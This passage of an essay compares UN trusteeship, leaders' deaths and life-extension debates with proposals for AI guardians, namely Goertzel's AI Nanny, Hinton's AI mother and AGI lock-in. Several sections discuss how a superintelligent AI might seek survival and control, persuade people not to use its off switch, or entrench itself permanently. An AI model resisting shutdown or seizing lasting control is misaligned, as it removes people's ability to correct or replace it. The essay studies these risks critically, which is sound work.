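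Unlike a court that reviews an adult's guardianship, the Council also reserved half its seats for guardians. A United Nations membership list for June 1960 shows seven states that ran trust territories and seven that did not. Decisions needed a majority, so the guardians could block any decision by voting together.

### Ten years for Somaliland

Britain captured Italian Somaliland in 1941 and ran it for the rest of the decade. The Somali Youth League, the main nationalist party, did not want Italy to return, and in 1948 it asked for ten years of international trusteeship followed by independence.

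The UN gave the Somalis their ten years, but with Italy as guardian. The General Assembly approved the plan by 48 votes to 7, with 3 abstentions, in *Question of the disposal of the former Italian colonies* (1949). Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines formed an Advisory Council based in Mogadishu, so Somalis with a complaint did not have to wait for a visiting mission. Italy took over in April 1950, but the ten years ran from the Assembly's approval of the detailed agreement that December, so Italy was due to leave on 2 December 1960.

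The trusteeship began with about three years of conflict between the Italians and the League. The Italians jailed some League members and dismissed others from the civil service, according to Country Studies, an online collection of national histories. The League responded with protests and civil disobedience and took its case to the Advisory Council, which tried to settle the disputes.

The Italians then handed over the administration in stages. The historian Annalisa Urbano describes a planned "Somalization" of the state, with elections in 1956 and 1959. Somalia had its own government and legislature from 1956. By 1959 Italian experts headed only five of the nineteen central departments, and Somalis had filled all the officer posts in the police, according to United Nations records of a Trusteeship Council meeting. The trusteeship agreement did not clearly require a constitution before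 independence, but, as Trunji (2018) explains in *The process of drafting the 1960 Somali Constitution*, the administration started drafting one to have it ready in time.

The economy was much less ready. A World Bank mission visited in 1956 and found that banana exports depended on Italy paying more than the market price. It expected annual deficits of roughly $6 million in both the budget and the balance of payments if the subsidy stopped. The mission thought aid to the new state should initially be planned over twenty years. In 1957 Cohen, the UN official in charge of trusteeship, told the Secretary-General in *Economic and Social problems of Somaliland under Italian Administration* that the question of Somaliland's viability was still "wide open".

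That June the Trusteeship Council proposed six ways to arrange outside help after 1960, including asking Italy to keep paying and setting up an international fund. None involved postponing independence.

In 1959 the Somali legislature asked to end the trusteeship early, and Italy agreed. According to a United Nations record, a Somali minister who addressed a committee about the date that year had to speak as a member of Italy's delegation. The General Assembly brought independence forward five months to 1 July 1960 in *Date of the independence of the Trust Territory of Somaliland* (1959). It declared the aims of trusteeship achieved, although it was still waiting for a new electoral law and a referendum on the constitution. Somalis did not vote on the constitution until June 1961, almost a year after independence.

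### Forty-seven years in the Pacific

The Pacific Islands territory covered more than two thousand islands that the United States had captured from Japan. Its trusteeship agreement took effect in July 1947. This was the only trust territory designated a "strategic area" under the UN Charter, which put the Security Council in charge instead of the General Assembly. The United States has a veto in the Security Council, so the UN could not change the terms of the trusteeship without the guardian's consent.

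Between 1946 and 1958 the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, nearly all of them during the trusteeship. After fallout from a hydrogen bomb reached inhabited islands in 1954, Marshall Islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests. The Trusteeship Council asked the United States to take precautions, and the tests continued for four more years. The Council was bolder on smaller matters. The United Nations' *Declaration on Independence for Colonial Countries and Peoples* records that in the late 1960s, after another petition, the Council asked the United States to improve shipping to the outer islands.

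For about fifteen years the United States spent little on the islands and restricted travel to them. In 1963 a mission sent by President Kennedy and led by the economist Anthony Solomon recommended investing in schools and public works and then holding a vote, in the hope that islanders would choose permanent ties with the United States. An elected Congress of Micronesia first met in 1965, but the American High Commissioner could veto its laws. A UN mission that visited the Marshalls in 1978 saw a sign that read "Please release us from the bondage of your trusteeship agreement", shown in a photograph in *United Nations Trusteeship Council*.

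The territory broke up. The Northern Mariana Islands joined the United States as a commonwealth. The Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia chose free association, in which a country governs itself while the United States defends it and gives it money. Palau wanted a similar arrangement, but its constitution required three-quarters of voters to approve any agreement that allowed nuclear weapons into the country, and the United States would not promise to keep them out. In repeated votes from 1983, a majority of voters supported the agreement, but never three-quarters. Palauans lowered the threshold to a simple majority in 1992, approved the agreement in 1993 and became independent in October 1994. The Trusteeship Council suspended its work a month later.

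Palauans were holding out for better terms during the last part of the delay, so it was not simply a case of a guardian refusing to leave. But they were bargaining with the country that paid for most of their government, and the trusteeship had no deadline that would have ended it if they had kept refusing.

### What the deadline changed

Somalia would probably have left trusteeship at about the same time without a deadline, because nationalist movements were growing and European states were giving up their colonies across Africa. The French Cameroons and French Togoland had no date at the start, yet both became independent before Somalia, and all seven African territories were out by July 1962. The deadline is therefore unlikely to explain why Somalia left after ten years while Palau, which had no deadline, stayed for forty-seven.

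The deadline still seems to have changed how people prepared. In 1957 the World Bank's findings would have given a guardian a good excuse to stay. Because the date was already fixed, the Trusteeship Council discussed how to pay for independence instead of whether Somalia could afford it. The date also gave Somali politicians a promise to hold Italy to from 1949, when most African colonies had none. It was an upper limit, since the Somalis could ask for independence sooner.

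What happened afterwards is even harder to attribute to the deadline. Somalia joined with the former British Somaliland on the day it became independent and had elected governments for nine years. The army seized power in 1969, and the state collapsed into civil war in 1991. Palau has had peaceful elected governments since 1994. Somalia had more than a million people and a border dispute with Ethiopia, and later fought a disastrous war there under a military dictator. Palau had two advantages that thirty-seven more years of Italian rule would not have given Somalia: a population of about 16,000 and an American guarantee of its defence.

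### Who decides when a people is ready

If no date is set for independence, someone has to judge whether the wards are ready, and under trusteeship the guardian largely made that judgment. It ran the schools, chose whom to promote, and wrote the annual report on the results. A guardian that wanted to keep a naval base also had a reason to judge those results poor.

A readiness test can therefore reward neglect, because a guardian that trains no local judges can truthfully report that the territory has none and needs more time. A fixed date removes that incentive, but it doesn't make the guardian train anyone.

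The standard was also debatable. Arthur Creech Jones, who ran Britain's colonial policy in the late 1940s, held that a territory had to be able to support itself financially and defend itself to be fully independent. Somalia would have failed that test in 1960. Palau would fail it today, as would several European countries, though nobody proposes to put those countries under a guardian.

Outside judges can also misjudge when a territory is ready for self-government. A UN mission that visited Tanganyika in 1954 thought it could govern itself within twenty to twenty-five years. Britain objected that even this was too definite. Tanganyika became independent seven years after the visit, and its first government handled the transition without anything like the collapse the longer estimate might have suggested.

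### Resolution 1514

In December 1960 the General Assembly rejected readiness tests for independence. Forty-three African and Asian states proposed what became resolution 1514, including Somalia, which had been independent for less than six months. The resolution declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It called for immediate steps to transfer all powers unconditionally to the peoples of the remaining territories.

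The vote was 89 to 0, with 9 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*. Of the five states that still ran trust territories, only New Zealand voted in favour, while Australia, Belgium, the United Kingdom and the United States abstained.

The demand for a transfer without conditions leaves little room to exempt a guardian who sincerely thought its wards unready, though such a guardian could claim that the sentence covers only pretexts, which are false reasons. Ignoring sincerity also makes practical sense, because other states could not reliably tell an honest guardian from one making excuses, and an honest guardian can still be wrong.

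However, the Assembly did not replace the test with a deadline. It rejected a Soviet proposal that every colony become independent by the end of 1961, by 47 votes to 29, with 22 abstentions. The resolution it adopted removed the guardians' main argument for delay but still let them decide when to leave.

Britain's representative argued for going case by case. Britain had 29 dependent territories with fewer than a million people each, including 14 with fewer than 100,000, and he thought such small populations needed to consider carefully what form of independence would suit them. Australia said that New Guinea's terrain made its task unusually difficult, and the United States wanted sound plans for whatever would replace colonial rule. These states had an interest in delay, but leaving early can do harm.

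The Belgian Congo, a colony outside the trusteeship system, was the obvious example. In January 1960 Belgium agreed to leave by the end of June, though the Congo had fewer than thirty university graduates. Within a week of independence the army mutinied, Belgian troops returned and the country began to break apart. But Belgium had ruled the Congo for over fifty years and was largely responsible for the lack of graduates. Letting it stay until it had done better would have rewarded the neglect. The Congolese needed an independence date far enough ahead to prepare for, and someone other than Belgium to check that they were being prepared. Somalia's arrangement was closer to this.

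### Bain's objection

William Bain, a scholar of international relations, would still have objected to trusteeship if it had had a better timetable. *Between Anarchy and Society* (Bain, 2003) connects colonial trusteeship with the international administration of Bosnia, Kosovo and East Timor after their wars. His earlier doctoral thesis, *The idea of trusteeship in international society*, describes the assumption behind all trusteeship, that the fit should rule the incapable for their own good and teach them as they do so.

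In a review of Bain's *Between Anarchy and Society*, Lang (2004) notes that Bain treats trusteeship sympathetically for most of the book and then condemns it. Bain concludes that trusteeship is "imperial by nature" and cannot be reconciled with respecting the dignity people have simply because they are human. Because he objects to trusteeship itself, good results such as better schools or a more peaceful country do not answer his objection.

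*Trusteeship and the concept of freedom* (2007) argues, against critics of the new international administrations, that the purpose of modern trusteeship is to expand freedom. That is plausible where courts and police have collapsed, since people there may be freer under a foreign administrator than under a local militia. But *In Praise of Folly* (Bain 2006) had already pointed out that these administrations promise to protect human rights while suspending part of them, the principle that nobody should be coerced without consent.

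Bain's principle needs an exception for children, who are human too. With that exception, his objection is convincing in the case of Somaliland. Somali adults were already running their own lives, and many lacked experience of running a modern state because colonial rule had denied it to them. A deadline limited how long they had to put up with trusteeship but did not justify it, just as a Roman father's death did not justify his power over a grown son.

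The League's request for ten years of trusteeship complicates this because it looks like a form of consent. If the UN had also accepted the League's views about Italy, and the League had clearly spoken for most Somalis, the arrangement would have been closer to hiring a guardian than to having one imposed.

### What made the guardians leave

The wards of the trusteeship system were adults whom foreign powers had wrongly classed as children. Italians had more money, weapons and formal schooling than Somalis, but they were not inherently more capable. Somalis could take over a police force within a few years because they had mostly lacked training and opportunity. The gap in ability between people and a superintelligent guardian could be real and permanent, which would make it easier for the guardian to claim that its wards were unready.

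States could also put pressure on one another. Italy had good reason to keep its promise, because it had lost the war, had given up its colonies in the 1947 peace treaty and did not get into the UN until 1955. The United States had a veto and the strongest navy in the world. The UN set a date for Italy, one of its weakest guardians, but had no way to impose one on the United States, its strongest. A superintelligent guardian would be in a stronger position than the United States was, perhaps with no rival powerful enough to object.

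The peoples themselves also resisted. Somalis marched, refused to cooperate and complained to the Advisory Council. Across Africa, strikes and nationalist parties made colonial rule more expensive, and voters in Europe had to pay for it. A superintelligent guardian might have no voters to answer to and might contain resistance easily. Even if it had a leaving date, such as the 200-year term that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed, the pressures that helped push Italy to leave might not exist when that date arrived.

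## What follows when powerful people die

A leaving date works only if somebody can make the guardian leave, but death removes a powerful person without anyone having to enforce it. Economists have studied what changes when someone at the top is gone by looking at scientists and national leaders who died while still working.

### Scientists who died mid-career

The physicist Max Planck wrote that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea on American life scientists. It started with 12,935 eminent researchers, about 5 per cent of the profession, and identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or winning grants. Their median age at death was 61.

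To identify the fields each star had been active in, they took the papers from the star's laboratory in the last five years of the star's life. For each paper, they used a search tool in PubMed, a database of medical research, to list other papers on the same topic, and they counted each list as one small field. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, for example, led twelve papers in his last five years and so contributed twelve fields. The 452 stars had 3,076 fields in total.

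Azoulay and his colleagues compared the dead stars' fields with 31,142 fields around stars who were still alive. The living stars were similar in age and had published in the same journals in the same years, and their papers had similar numbers of authors and citations. If output in a dead star's field rose more than in the matched fields over the same years, they attributed the difference to the death. The two groups of fields had followed similar paths before the deaths.

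After a star died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the field, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. These figures exclude the star's own papers. Co-authors had written only about a ninth of the papers, so total output rose by about 5 per cent, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The outsiders' output of papers among the most cited 1 per cent rose by 38 per cent, while their output of little-cited papers hardly changed. Most of these outsiders had not worked in the field before. They used newer ideas from elsewhere to study the field's usual questions, and they seldom overturned its accepted views.

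The stars had not kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 sat on government grant-review panels in the five years before they died, and only three edited journals. Outsiders' output rose most in the fields that had lost the most-cited stars, so Azoulay and colleagues concluded that people had been reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. A star's co-authors could still hinder outsiders after the star's death. Where many of them sat on grant panels, outsiders' output showed no measurable rise.

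It is unclear whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers did not publish more in total, because they wrote less in the fields they had come from. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues said that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". In the published version they are more cautious, noting that a dominant figure can help a young field by getting people to build on shared methods. The effect was small for stars who died old. Perhaps they had already begun to give up their position, which an ageless star might never do.

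### Leaders who died in office

The difference a national leader makes is hard to measure because the economy affects when leaders leave. American voters, for example, are more likely to re-elect a president in a boom. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since a heart attack or a plane crash is unlikely to depend on last year's growth. They left out assassinations and found 77 such deaths in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 57 of them with usable data.

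For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. A country's growth always varies, so they checked whether it changed more around these deaths than at other times. The variance of the changes was 31 per cent higher than normal. They estimated that replacing an average leader with one better than about five in six would raise growth by roughly 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years that would make a country about 16 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been.

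The effect came from autocracies. The deaths of 29 autocrats shifted growth, with a corresponding estimate of 2.1 points a year, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among the autocrats, the shifts were clearest in countries without political parties, though only nine of the deaths occurred there.

Growth changed dramatically after some of the deaths. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 per cent afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4 per cent a year. But across all 57 deaths the average change was almost exactly zero, because growth fell after some deaths and rose after others. In a draft, Jones and Olken (2003) had reported that growth improved substantially after an autocrat died. By 2005 they estimated an improvement of only 0.4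 percentage points a year, which they could not reliably distinguish from the slight decline after democratic leaders died.

They also found that neither a leader's age nor time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall, so there was no sign that old or long-serving leaders in general held their countries back. *Leader Value Added*, a later World Bank paper, adds that we can learn little about any particular leader from results like these.

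### Good results and the right to rule

Neither study measures legitimacy. If growth had risen after every one of the 29 autocrats died, that would show they had governed badly, but an elected president who governs badly still has the right to finish her term. Similarly, if a country grew poorer after the death of a general who had seized power, that would not show he had been entitled to seize it. The scientists did not rule anyone, and a biologist does nothing wrong by being so good that others avoid her subject.

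The findings are more useful for judging the stakes if a powerful figure never leaves. People in an autocracy depend heavily on the quality of one person, and when that person dies, the successor may be better or worse. An ageless ruler would stay in place, good or bad. If the estimate of 2.1 points held for a century, a country with a ruler better than five in six would end up about eight times richer than the same country under an average ruler, and one with a ruler as far below average would end up poorer by a similar factor. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but it shows why an ageless ruler's quality matters so much.

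In the research on scientists, the stars discouraged newcomers without giving any orders, just by being there and being better. A superintelligent guardian that gave up its authority but stayed around might have the same effect. People might be legally free to run their own affairs and still not bother to try.

### Should the old make way?

Philosophers have argued about succession most directly when discussing medicine that might let people live for centuries. Hans Jonas made one of the best-known arguments against such life extension in *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (1992). He argued that the world has limited room, so if people stopped dying, they would also have to stop having children. He thought this would be a serious loss because no amount of experience can replace the perspective of newcomers, who see the world for the first time and ask about things their elders stopped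 noticing long ago.

Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, argued in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001) that parents' wish for endless youth conflicts with devotion to their children. He thought children can flourish fully only if their parents eventually make way for them.

Francis Fukuyama made a more political argument in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He thought that people form their basic outlook when young and rarely change it much, so societies adapt partly because generations replace one another. If people at the top of companies, universities and governments stayed healthy for another fifty years, those below them would have to wait longer to take over and put their own ideas into practice. He also worried about dictators, since a country with no lawful way to remove its ruler may have to wait for him to die.

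The deaths of star scientists give Fukuyama some support, because new ideas arrived after the stars died. They fit Jonas's view less well, because the people who brought those ideas were mostly established scientists from other fields and rarely beginners. So these fields had lacked room for outsiders more than they had lacked youth.

Christine Overall, in *Aging, Death, and Human Longevity* (2003), and John K. Davis, in *New Methuselahs* (2018), among others, reply that societies can get turnover without death, through retirement and term limits. A professor's job opens up whether she retires or dies at seventy, but if she retires, she can enjoy the years that follow. Letting people die therefore seems an excessive way to stop them from holding on to positions.

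The reply has considerable support, because countries already replace their leaders more often through rules than through death. Jones and Olken recorded how nearly 1,200 terms of national leadership ended. Lost elections ended 310, term limits ended 178, and the leader's death ended 105.

Retirement rules also affect when people leave their jobs. American colleges could make professors retire at seventy until 1994, when a change in federal law took effect. Orley Ashenfelter and David Card found in *Did the Elimination of Mandatory Retirement Affect Faculty Retirement?* (2002) that far fewer professors left at seventy or seventy-one after the change. Many had evidently been leaving because they had to, so people with very long lives might not step down voluntarily.

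But term limits need someone able to enforce them. American presidents kept to two terms by custom until Franklin Roosevelt won a third and then a fourth. He stayed in office until he died in 1945, and the country added the limit to its constitution only in 1951. The limit has held since then because courts, election officials and voters would not accept a third term. China's constitution also limited its president to two terms, but the legislature removed the limit in 2018, while Xi Jinping held the office. The ruling party controls the legislature and Xi led the party, so nobody outside his control could enforce the limit. A dictator's death may come late and at an arbitrary time, but it ends his rule without his cooperation, even if nobody else dares to oppose him.

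Term limits would not remove some kinds of power. Hardly any of the 452 scientists held a post that a term limit could have taken away. Mandatory retirement would have closed their laboratories, but a retired star who stayed sharp for another two centuries might still discourage others from entering their field. Term limits would not affect wealth either, such as the house and savings that the ageless mother kept. A defender of long lives could propose taxing very old fortunes, but someone would need enough power to collect the taxes.

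Among humans, it is reasonable to expect a state to enforce term limits. A president who lived to three hundred would still be one person who needed soldiers and officials to carry out her orders. Overall and Davis can therefore assume a state stronger than any of its long-lived citizens. Nobody can assume this with a superintelligent guardian, because the guardian might itself be the strongest power in the state. A term limit would then last only as long as the guardian chose to comply.

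### Rule without successors

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove most of what has made governments change in the past. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think someone could use AGI to build an institution that pursued the same values for millions of years, but they do not claim that this is likely.

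| Cause of change | Example from the past | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "thousand-year" Reich lasted twelve years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and spare copies survive accidents |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | One power might be too far ahead for any invention to unseat it |
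| Rebellion | Soldiers launch coups, or stand aside while others do | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and police |

It is unclear how much the ageing and death of leaders have mattered. The economist Bryan Caplan thought that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but the researcher Anders Sandberg calculated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

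Both could be right, because most dictators fall before they grow old. Suppose that each year a dictator has a one in twelve chance of losing power and a one in twenty-four chance of dying (I chose these numbers to match Sandberg's estimate of four extra years). Together these come to about one in eight, so the average rule lasts about eight years. Without ageing it would last twelve. If the dictator could die but not lose power in any other way, the average would be twenty-four years. Without either risk the rule would never end. So curing ageing might do little to prolong dictatorships by itself, but a great deal once rebellion had become impossible.

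Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how an institution could keep its values, starting with how to record them. Writing doesn't preserve the judgement behind the words. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. A founder could instead spend years explaining their views to an AI, which could then apply them to new cases. It might also become possible to copy a human mind into a computer and keep consulting it.

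The institution would next have to protect this record from damage. If a computer stores three copies of the data and each has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 0.001 per cent. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies in many places.

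To outlast its founder, a regime would also need staff who shared its values. Human officials have their own ambitions, and a chosen heir may want something different from the ruler who chose him. Deng Xiaoping, who took over two years after Mao's death, moved China towards a market economy. AI staff could be built to carry out only the founder's wishes, but that would require solving the alignment problem, which nobody has done yet.

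Even well-aligned systems might change their values as they learned. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needed to know and ask for its verdict. It could also consult many copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority, which would cancel out random changes. A very cautious institution might ban any line of thought that seemed likely to change its values, even if this stopped all progress in philosophy.

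Finally, it would have to keep anyone else from overthrowing it. An institution that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces could build loyal AI systems in far greater numbers than its opponents could. It could then watch everyone closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction or setting up a rival power.

Finnveden and his co-authors are confident about preserving information and resisting opponents, but less confident about aligning AI systems and keeping their values from drifting. They also see uses for stability that most people would welcome. An institution could be built to resist all change except the kinds its founders approved of, such as change by democratic vote. In principle, a guardian could be made to keep a promise to leave as reliably as it could be made to stay.

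In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill answers the objection that, apart from preventing extinction, nothing people do now will matter in the very long run because its effects will "wash out". In his summary of the paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he calls death a natural brake on how long any set of values or power structure can last. Digital minds would not age, and they could move to new hardware when the old wore out. He compares an AI-enforced constitution to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and treat their answers as final.

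Some critics doubt that any group could keep the same character and share of power for so long, even if none of its members died. Robin Hanson had already given a reason for such doubts in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of copied human minds. He expected these minds to become less flexible with experience, much as old software becomes harder to modify, until newer ones outcompeted them. An institution could avoid this by restarting its systems from their original state, but they would lose everything they had learned since the founding. That would be a serious handicap if the institution had a rival, but perhaps not otherwise. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a single power could become dominant enough to have no rivals.

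The critics also ask whether another century of alignment research would make lock-in more likely. It might well, because lock-in depends on AI systems that reliably do what their founders wanted, and the research that would make a guardian trustworthy could also make it permanent.

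## Two proposals for an AI guardian: Goertzel's nanny and Hinton's mother

Two AI researchers have modeled an AI guardian on someone who cares for small children. Ben Goertzel proposed an AI nanny that would give up its power within 200 years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, has proposed an AI mother whose role has no set end date.

### A nanny that goes away

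In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) worried about the Singularity, a predicted point at which machines more intelligent than people transform the world faster than anyone can follow. He thought nobody could stop technology from advancing, and that small groups could do more and more damage with less money and skill. An AI far beyond human intelligence might keep everyone safe, but nobody knew how to build one that would reliably stay friendly. He also disliked the idea of restricting new technology forever. So he suggested first building a less advanced machine to keep order while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted.

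He called it a nanny because a nanny watches over children while they grow up "and then goes away". It would be roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes, which he considered a modest advantage. It would also be connected to surveillance systems around the world and control a huge number of robots. Goertzel sketched seven goals for it:

- avoid changing its own goals
- avoid changing its own intelligence quickly
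- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food and housing
- prevent new technologies that would threaten its other goals
- avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it may have misunderstood its goals

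Unlike a human nanny, whose employers, the parents, can dismiss her, the AI Nanny would have no employer with that power. In his essay, Goertzel replies only "Oops" to one of the complaints he had heard, that somebody might notice a fatal flaw soon after people switched the nanny on, when they could no longer undo the mistake.

### Where the power goes

Children who outgrow their nanny start running their own lives, but when the AI Nanny leaves, a more intelligent AI replaces it and takes control of the world. Most people would probably remain wards.

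Goertzel does expect humanity to have grown up by then. But he means that people will have collectively learned how to create a good Singularity, which is more like finishing a research project than coming of age. A woman who was running her own life well when the nanny took over would stay under its control because scientists had not yet solved a problem about AI.

Doing this research would give people some influence over their next guardian, as if children could design their next nanny. However, the mandate requires only that the successor be more intelligent. People might be able to block a successor they disliked, because the nanny should avoid doing what a strong majority would oppose, but the list doesn't require anyone to approve the choice.

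Some wards might also become more than human. Goertzel wanted to make copies of himself, some of which would stay much as he was and never die, while others would merge with immensely powerful AI minds. He wanted everyone else to have the same choice. People who merged might share the successor's power, but those who preferred to remain as they were would live under it.

Goertzel admitted that 200 years was a "somewhat arbitrary" number. A child born on the day the nanny took over who lived to 85 would die 115 years before the nanny's rule ended. If it had abolished involuntary death by then, the child could live to see the handover. The child would have to survive to be freed, whereas Roman sons were freed by their guardian's death.

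In an academic version of the proposal, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) also considered a nanny that would prevent the Singularity "eternally". So the nanny would work just as well without a leaving date.

### Would the nanny leave?

Althaus (2011) brought the proposal to LessWrong in *LINK*, where several readers doubted that the handover would happen. Richard Kennaway wrote that temporary emergency measures tend to become permanent. Robert Peel introduced Britain's present income tax as a temporary measure in 1842. It still expires every year, but Parliament always renews it.

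Goertzel did not join the discussion, but he had largely conceded Kennaway's point when he answered a similar complaint in his essay. He wrote that if the 200 years passed and people still didn't know how to create a good Singularity, they could launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries. They might also give it a more sophisticated condition for handing over, if they or the nanny had thought of one.

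Renewal would be less troubling if people could freely refuse it. British voters can elect a Parliament that will let the income tax lapse. But after 200 years, most people might never have lived without the nanny, and it could probably persuade them to keep it. The nanny's goals could also conflict. If most people feared the successor and wanted the nanny to stay, its mandate would require it to leave, but leaving would violate its goal of not acting against the majority. Goertzel does not say which should take priority.

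A commenter called jimrandomh thought the proposal had some merit but that two of its other goals conflicted. The nanny must prevent threatening technologies and also let a more intelligent AI take over, but that AI would itself be a threatening technology, and somebody would have to research and test it first. Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, suggested that the ban should probably cover only unauthorised or unsupervised work.

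Shulman's change would remove the contradiction, but it would put the nanny in charge of research into its own replacement. States running trust territories were in a similar position when they reported on whether their wards were ready for independence. Goertzel would answer that those states had selfish reasons to stay. He argued in the essay that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that an AI with fixed goals has no reason to become greedy. Even if he is right, the nanny could reject one successor after another out of caution, because any candidate might threaten its other goals.

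At the handover, the nanny would also have to judge a system more intelligent than itself. This reverses the comparison Goertzel used to explain how the nanny would spot people building dangerous machines, in which the nanny was like an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps.

Jimrandomh had other doubts about the goals. Whether people object to a plan depends partly on how someone presents it, and the nanny could make a bad plan sound attractive or split it into steps that looked harmless. People might come to trust it so much that they stopped objecting to anything. Its understanding of its goals could also drift as the world changed, even if it never rewrote them. For these reasons, jimrandomh thought a limit on an AI's self-improvement made sense as a short stage in testing, but not for two centuries while the AI controlled the world.

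Goertzel accepted that nobody could specify the nanny's goals perfectly. He relied on its openness to correction, but admitted that it might misunderstand that goal too. Other readers thought that anyone who could reliably program such goals would already have solved most of the problem of building a friendly AI. Goertzel disagreed because his nanny would not radically redesign itself, and he thought it much harder to keep an AI's goals stable through such a redesign. That seems right, but the builders would still have to specify the goals correctly at the start.

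He was relaxed about the nanny staying longer than necessary. If people solved the problem after only twenty years, they would have to wait another 180, but he expected them to have a good time and told them to be patient. This is hard to reconcile with a mandate to hand over "within" 200 years, which should allow the nanny to leave early. The Somalis also had a fixed date for independence, but they were able to ask for an earlier one and got it.

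Other states backed the Somalis' date, whereas only the nanny's own goals would hold it to its date. This could work if the builders specified the mandate correctly, because the nanny's reluctance to change its goals would preserve its instruction to leave. That reluctance would also preserve any mistake in the mandate.

### Hinton's argument for a mother

Hinton made his proposal at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He warned that intelligent AI systems will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He explained his reasoning at greater length in an interview with Zhao (2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*).

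Hinton thinks an AI much smarter than people could take over if it wanted to, so people have to make sure it doesn't want to. An off switch wouldn't be enough, because the AI could persuade whoever was in charge of the switch not to use it. He says technology executives imagine themselves as the boss and the AI as a brilliant assistant, but he considers that arrangement hopeless once the assistant is far more intelligent than they are.

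Hinton therefore looked for cases in which a less intelligent being controls a much more intelligent one. The only one he knows of is a baby controlling its mother. Evolution gave mothers strong instincts so that babies would survive. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to it, and she cares about it. He wants engineers to build AI that similarly cares more about people than about itself.

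A superintelligent AI could rewrite its own code and remove this instinct, but Hinton expects it would not want to. He says most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts turned off, even if this would let them ignore the crying, because they know it would be bad for the baby. If one AI mother did turn against people, he thinks the other AI mothers might be able to control her.

When he spoke to Zhao, he had held this view for only a few months and said he had not read all the literature. In Toronto in April 2026, he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit. ABC Color reports that he returned to it at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, saying that a mother might long to sleep while her baby cries but would not want to lose the instinct that keeps her awake. He is not reported to have given a date or condition for the mother's power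 to end at any of these appearances.

Hinton's argument about the instinct is plausible, because anyone who cares about something has a reason to keep caring about it. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tested part of the idea with small neural networks in a simulated world. An AI "child" had its own rewarding task but sometimes had to interrupt it to bring a thirsty person water. After training by a "mother" network, the child kept helping once the mother had gone, even when its own task became more rewarding. It did so because a protected rule blocked harmful actions before the child could choose them. Hinton's argument depends on whether the child would choose to keep that rule if it could remove it, and Balogh found no general answer to that question.

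### "You can't fire your mother"

Writers often quote Hinton as saying that people need AI mothers instead of AI assistants. The fullest version, in 21st Century Tech's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns AI Developers To Give The Technology “Motherly Instincts”*, adds, "An assistant is someone you can fire. You can't fire your mother, thankfully." That article discusses a friend's LinkedIn post about an interview at the Las Vegas conference. Boran (2026) repeats a shorter version in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*.

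These accounts are second-hand, and no recording or transcript seems to be available to confirm the wording. The contrast between an assistant and a mother is certainly Hinton's. He told Zhao that the executives' picture of an AI assistant was hopeless, and according to ABC Color's Spanish report, he said in Tenerife that people should think of AI systems as mothers, not as "our ridiculous assistants".

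If he did make the remark about firing, it is revealing. Nobody can fire their mother, but this is harmless in an ordinary family because the mother's authority ends by itself. A woman of thirty can move to another city, ignore her mother's advice about money and still ring her on Sundays.

An AI mother's authority might never end, and there might be no court strong enough to remove her. Other AI mothers could perhaps restrain her, but then the guardians would be supervising one another, as the states governing trust territories partly did on the Trusteeship Council. They might stop one of them from killing people, but they would have less reason to object if she kept treating adults as children, since they would all be doing the same.

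### What the baby controls

Hinton describes the baby as controlling its mother, which makes it sound as though people would be in charge. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but she decides whether it needs milk, medicine or a clean nappy. If the baby screams during a vaccination, she comforts it and lets the nurse continue.

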